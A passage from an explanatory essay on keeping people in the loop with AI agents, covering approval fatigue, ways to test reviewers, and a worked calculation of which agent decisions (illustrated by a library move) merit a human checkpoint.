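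Many of the remedies reduce the number of approval requests. An agent can act freely within agreed limits, and it can finish a unit of work before presenting the related changes together. Software can check whatever needs no judgement. A person would still have to explicitly verify consequential steps, perhaps by choosing among several options instead of accepting or rejecting one.

An organisation can also test reviewers by planting known errors, or watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. It can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and avoid giving the job to someone who benefits from a quick approval. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to rate employees. They collected these remedies from research on automation, medicine and interface design, and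 have not tested the combination on people who supervise agents.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. Designing around today's difficulties may therefore burden everyone with restrictions that nobody will need in a few years. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a plan with many steps, which is much harder to track. They add that reports of mental strain are growing, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

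The comparison with search engines is the best part of this reply. People adapt when they can see their mistakes. Marvin's users got immediate feedback, but a developer who approves a bad dependency may not find out for months, and may never trace the problem to that approval. Approval fatigue is a kind of adaptation to requests that are almost always harmless.

The evidence of mental strain is weaker, because it comes largely from personal reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The speed of change also partly supports the objection, since safeguards designed for today's agents could become outdated as quickly as users' habits. Experienced users do learn which requests deserve attention, so it makes sense to let them widen an agent's limits for familiar, reversible work.

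### Choosing the checkpoints

Since attention is limited, a team has to choose which decisions are worth stopping for. Lindley and colleagues suggest looking for actions that are hard to reverse, that hand responsibility to someone else or that commit the team to one interpretation. Reichel and colleagues also consider the human attention and rework required. A simple calculation combines these considerations.

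A checkpoint takes the time a person needs to judge the decision, but it sometimes saves the extra work of correcting a mistake later. The average time saved is the chance that the decision is wrong, times the chance that the person notices, times the extra work avoided. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has picked a bad dependency, the developer would notice a bad one four times out of five, and replacing it later would take ten hours longer than replacing it now. The checkpoint then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 600 = 48 minutes, so it is worthwhile if the developer needs 15 minutes to judge the choice. It would not be worthwhile if replacing the dependency later took less than about three extra hours (15 ÷ 0.08 = 187.5 minutes).

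The same calculation shows why a pause can come too early. If the agent has not yet compared the candidates and the developer would notice a bad choice only one time in five, the average saving falls to 12 minutes, which is less time than the check takes.

Here are four decisions from the library move, with invented times and the same chances of a mistake and of noticing it.

| Decision | Time to judge it | Extra work if Ruth finds a mistake later | Average saving |
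|---|---|---|---|
| What "disruption" means | 5 minutes | 10 hours | 48 minutes |
| Order of the rooms | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 24 minutes |
| Route of every trolley | 60 minutes | 10 hours | 48 minutes |
| Tea rota | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | Under 1 minute |

Ruth should check the meaning of "disruption" and the order of the rooms, because almost everything later depends on them and she can judge them quickly. The tea rota can go ahead without her. The trolley routes matter as much as the meaning of "disruption", but reading them all takes longer than it saves on average. The agent could instead show her only the places where two routes meet at the lift. If that took 15 minutes and she caught half as many mistakes, the check would save 24 minutes on average and be worth doing. So a decision that takes too long to understand may still merit a checkpoint if the agent can present it more briefly.

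Some actions can't be corrected later. Suppose the agent proposes sending 2,000 withdrawn books for pulping, and Ruth needs 20 minutes to check the list. Even if the chance of a serious mistake is only 1 per cent, checking is worthwhile if the loss would be worth more than about 42 hours of her time (20 ÷ 0.008 = 2,500 minutes). If the list might include the only copies of the town's old newspapers, she should read it. She could also have the books stored for a month first, which would make the action reversible and let her read the list when she has time. Programmers do something similar when they let an agent work on a separate copy of the code.

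Adding checkpoints makes each one less effective if people get tired. If Ruth faces so many that she notices only three mistakes in ten, checking the room order takes 10 minutes and saves an average of 9. The trivial checks would then have made an important one not worth doing. This is a reason to remove the approval for the tea rota, even though it takes only two minutes.

The chance of a mistake is usually the hardest figure to estimate. On unfamiliar work, a team can start with frequent checkpoints and remove those where reviewers never find a mistake. But reviewers may find nothing because they have stopped reading. The team can check for this by planting an error.

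Old decisions are sometimes worth a checkpoint too. On day nine, before the agent follows the instruction "children's room last", it can show Ruth the reason she gave and ask whether it is still true. She can answer in seconds because she wrote the reason herself. If the file contained only the instruction, she would have to work out why she gave it.

An agent can keep doing some work during a pause. While Ruth considers the room order, the agent can draft signs for the new building, since these don't depend on her answer. It should not book volunteers for particular rooms, because she might then hesitate to change the order.

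The person at the checkpoint must also be able to judge the decision. In the scientific team, a single analysis could need a biologist for one question and a statistician for another, and it was rarely clear from the code who should check what. A designer who has never heard of label leakage will not find it, however long the agent waits. The agent should then send the question to someone who can answer it or, if nobody is available, take only steps the team can undo.
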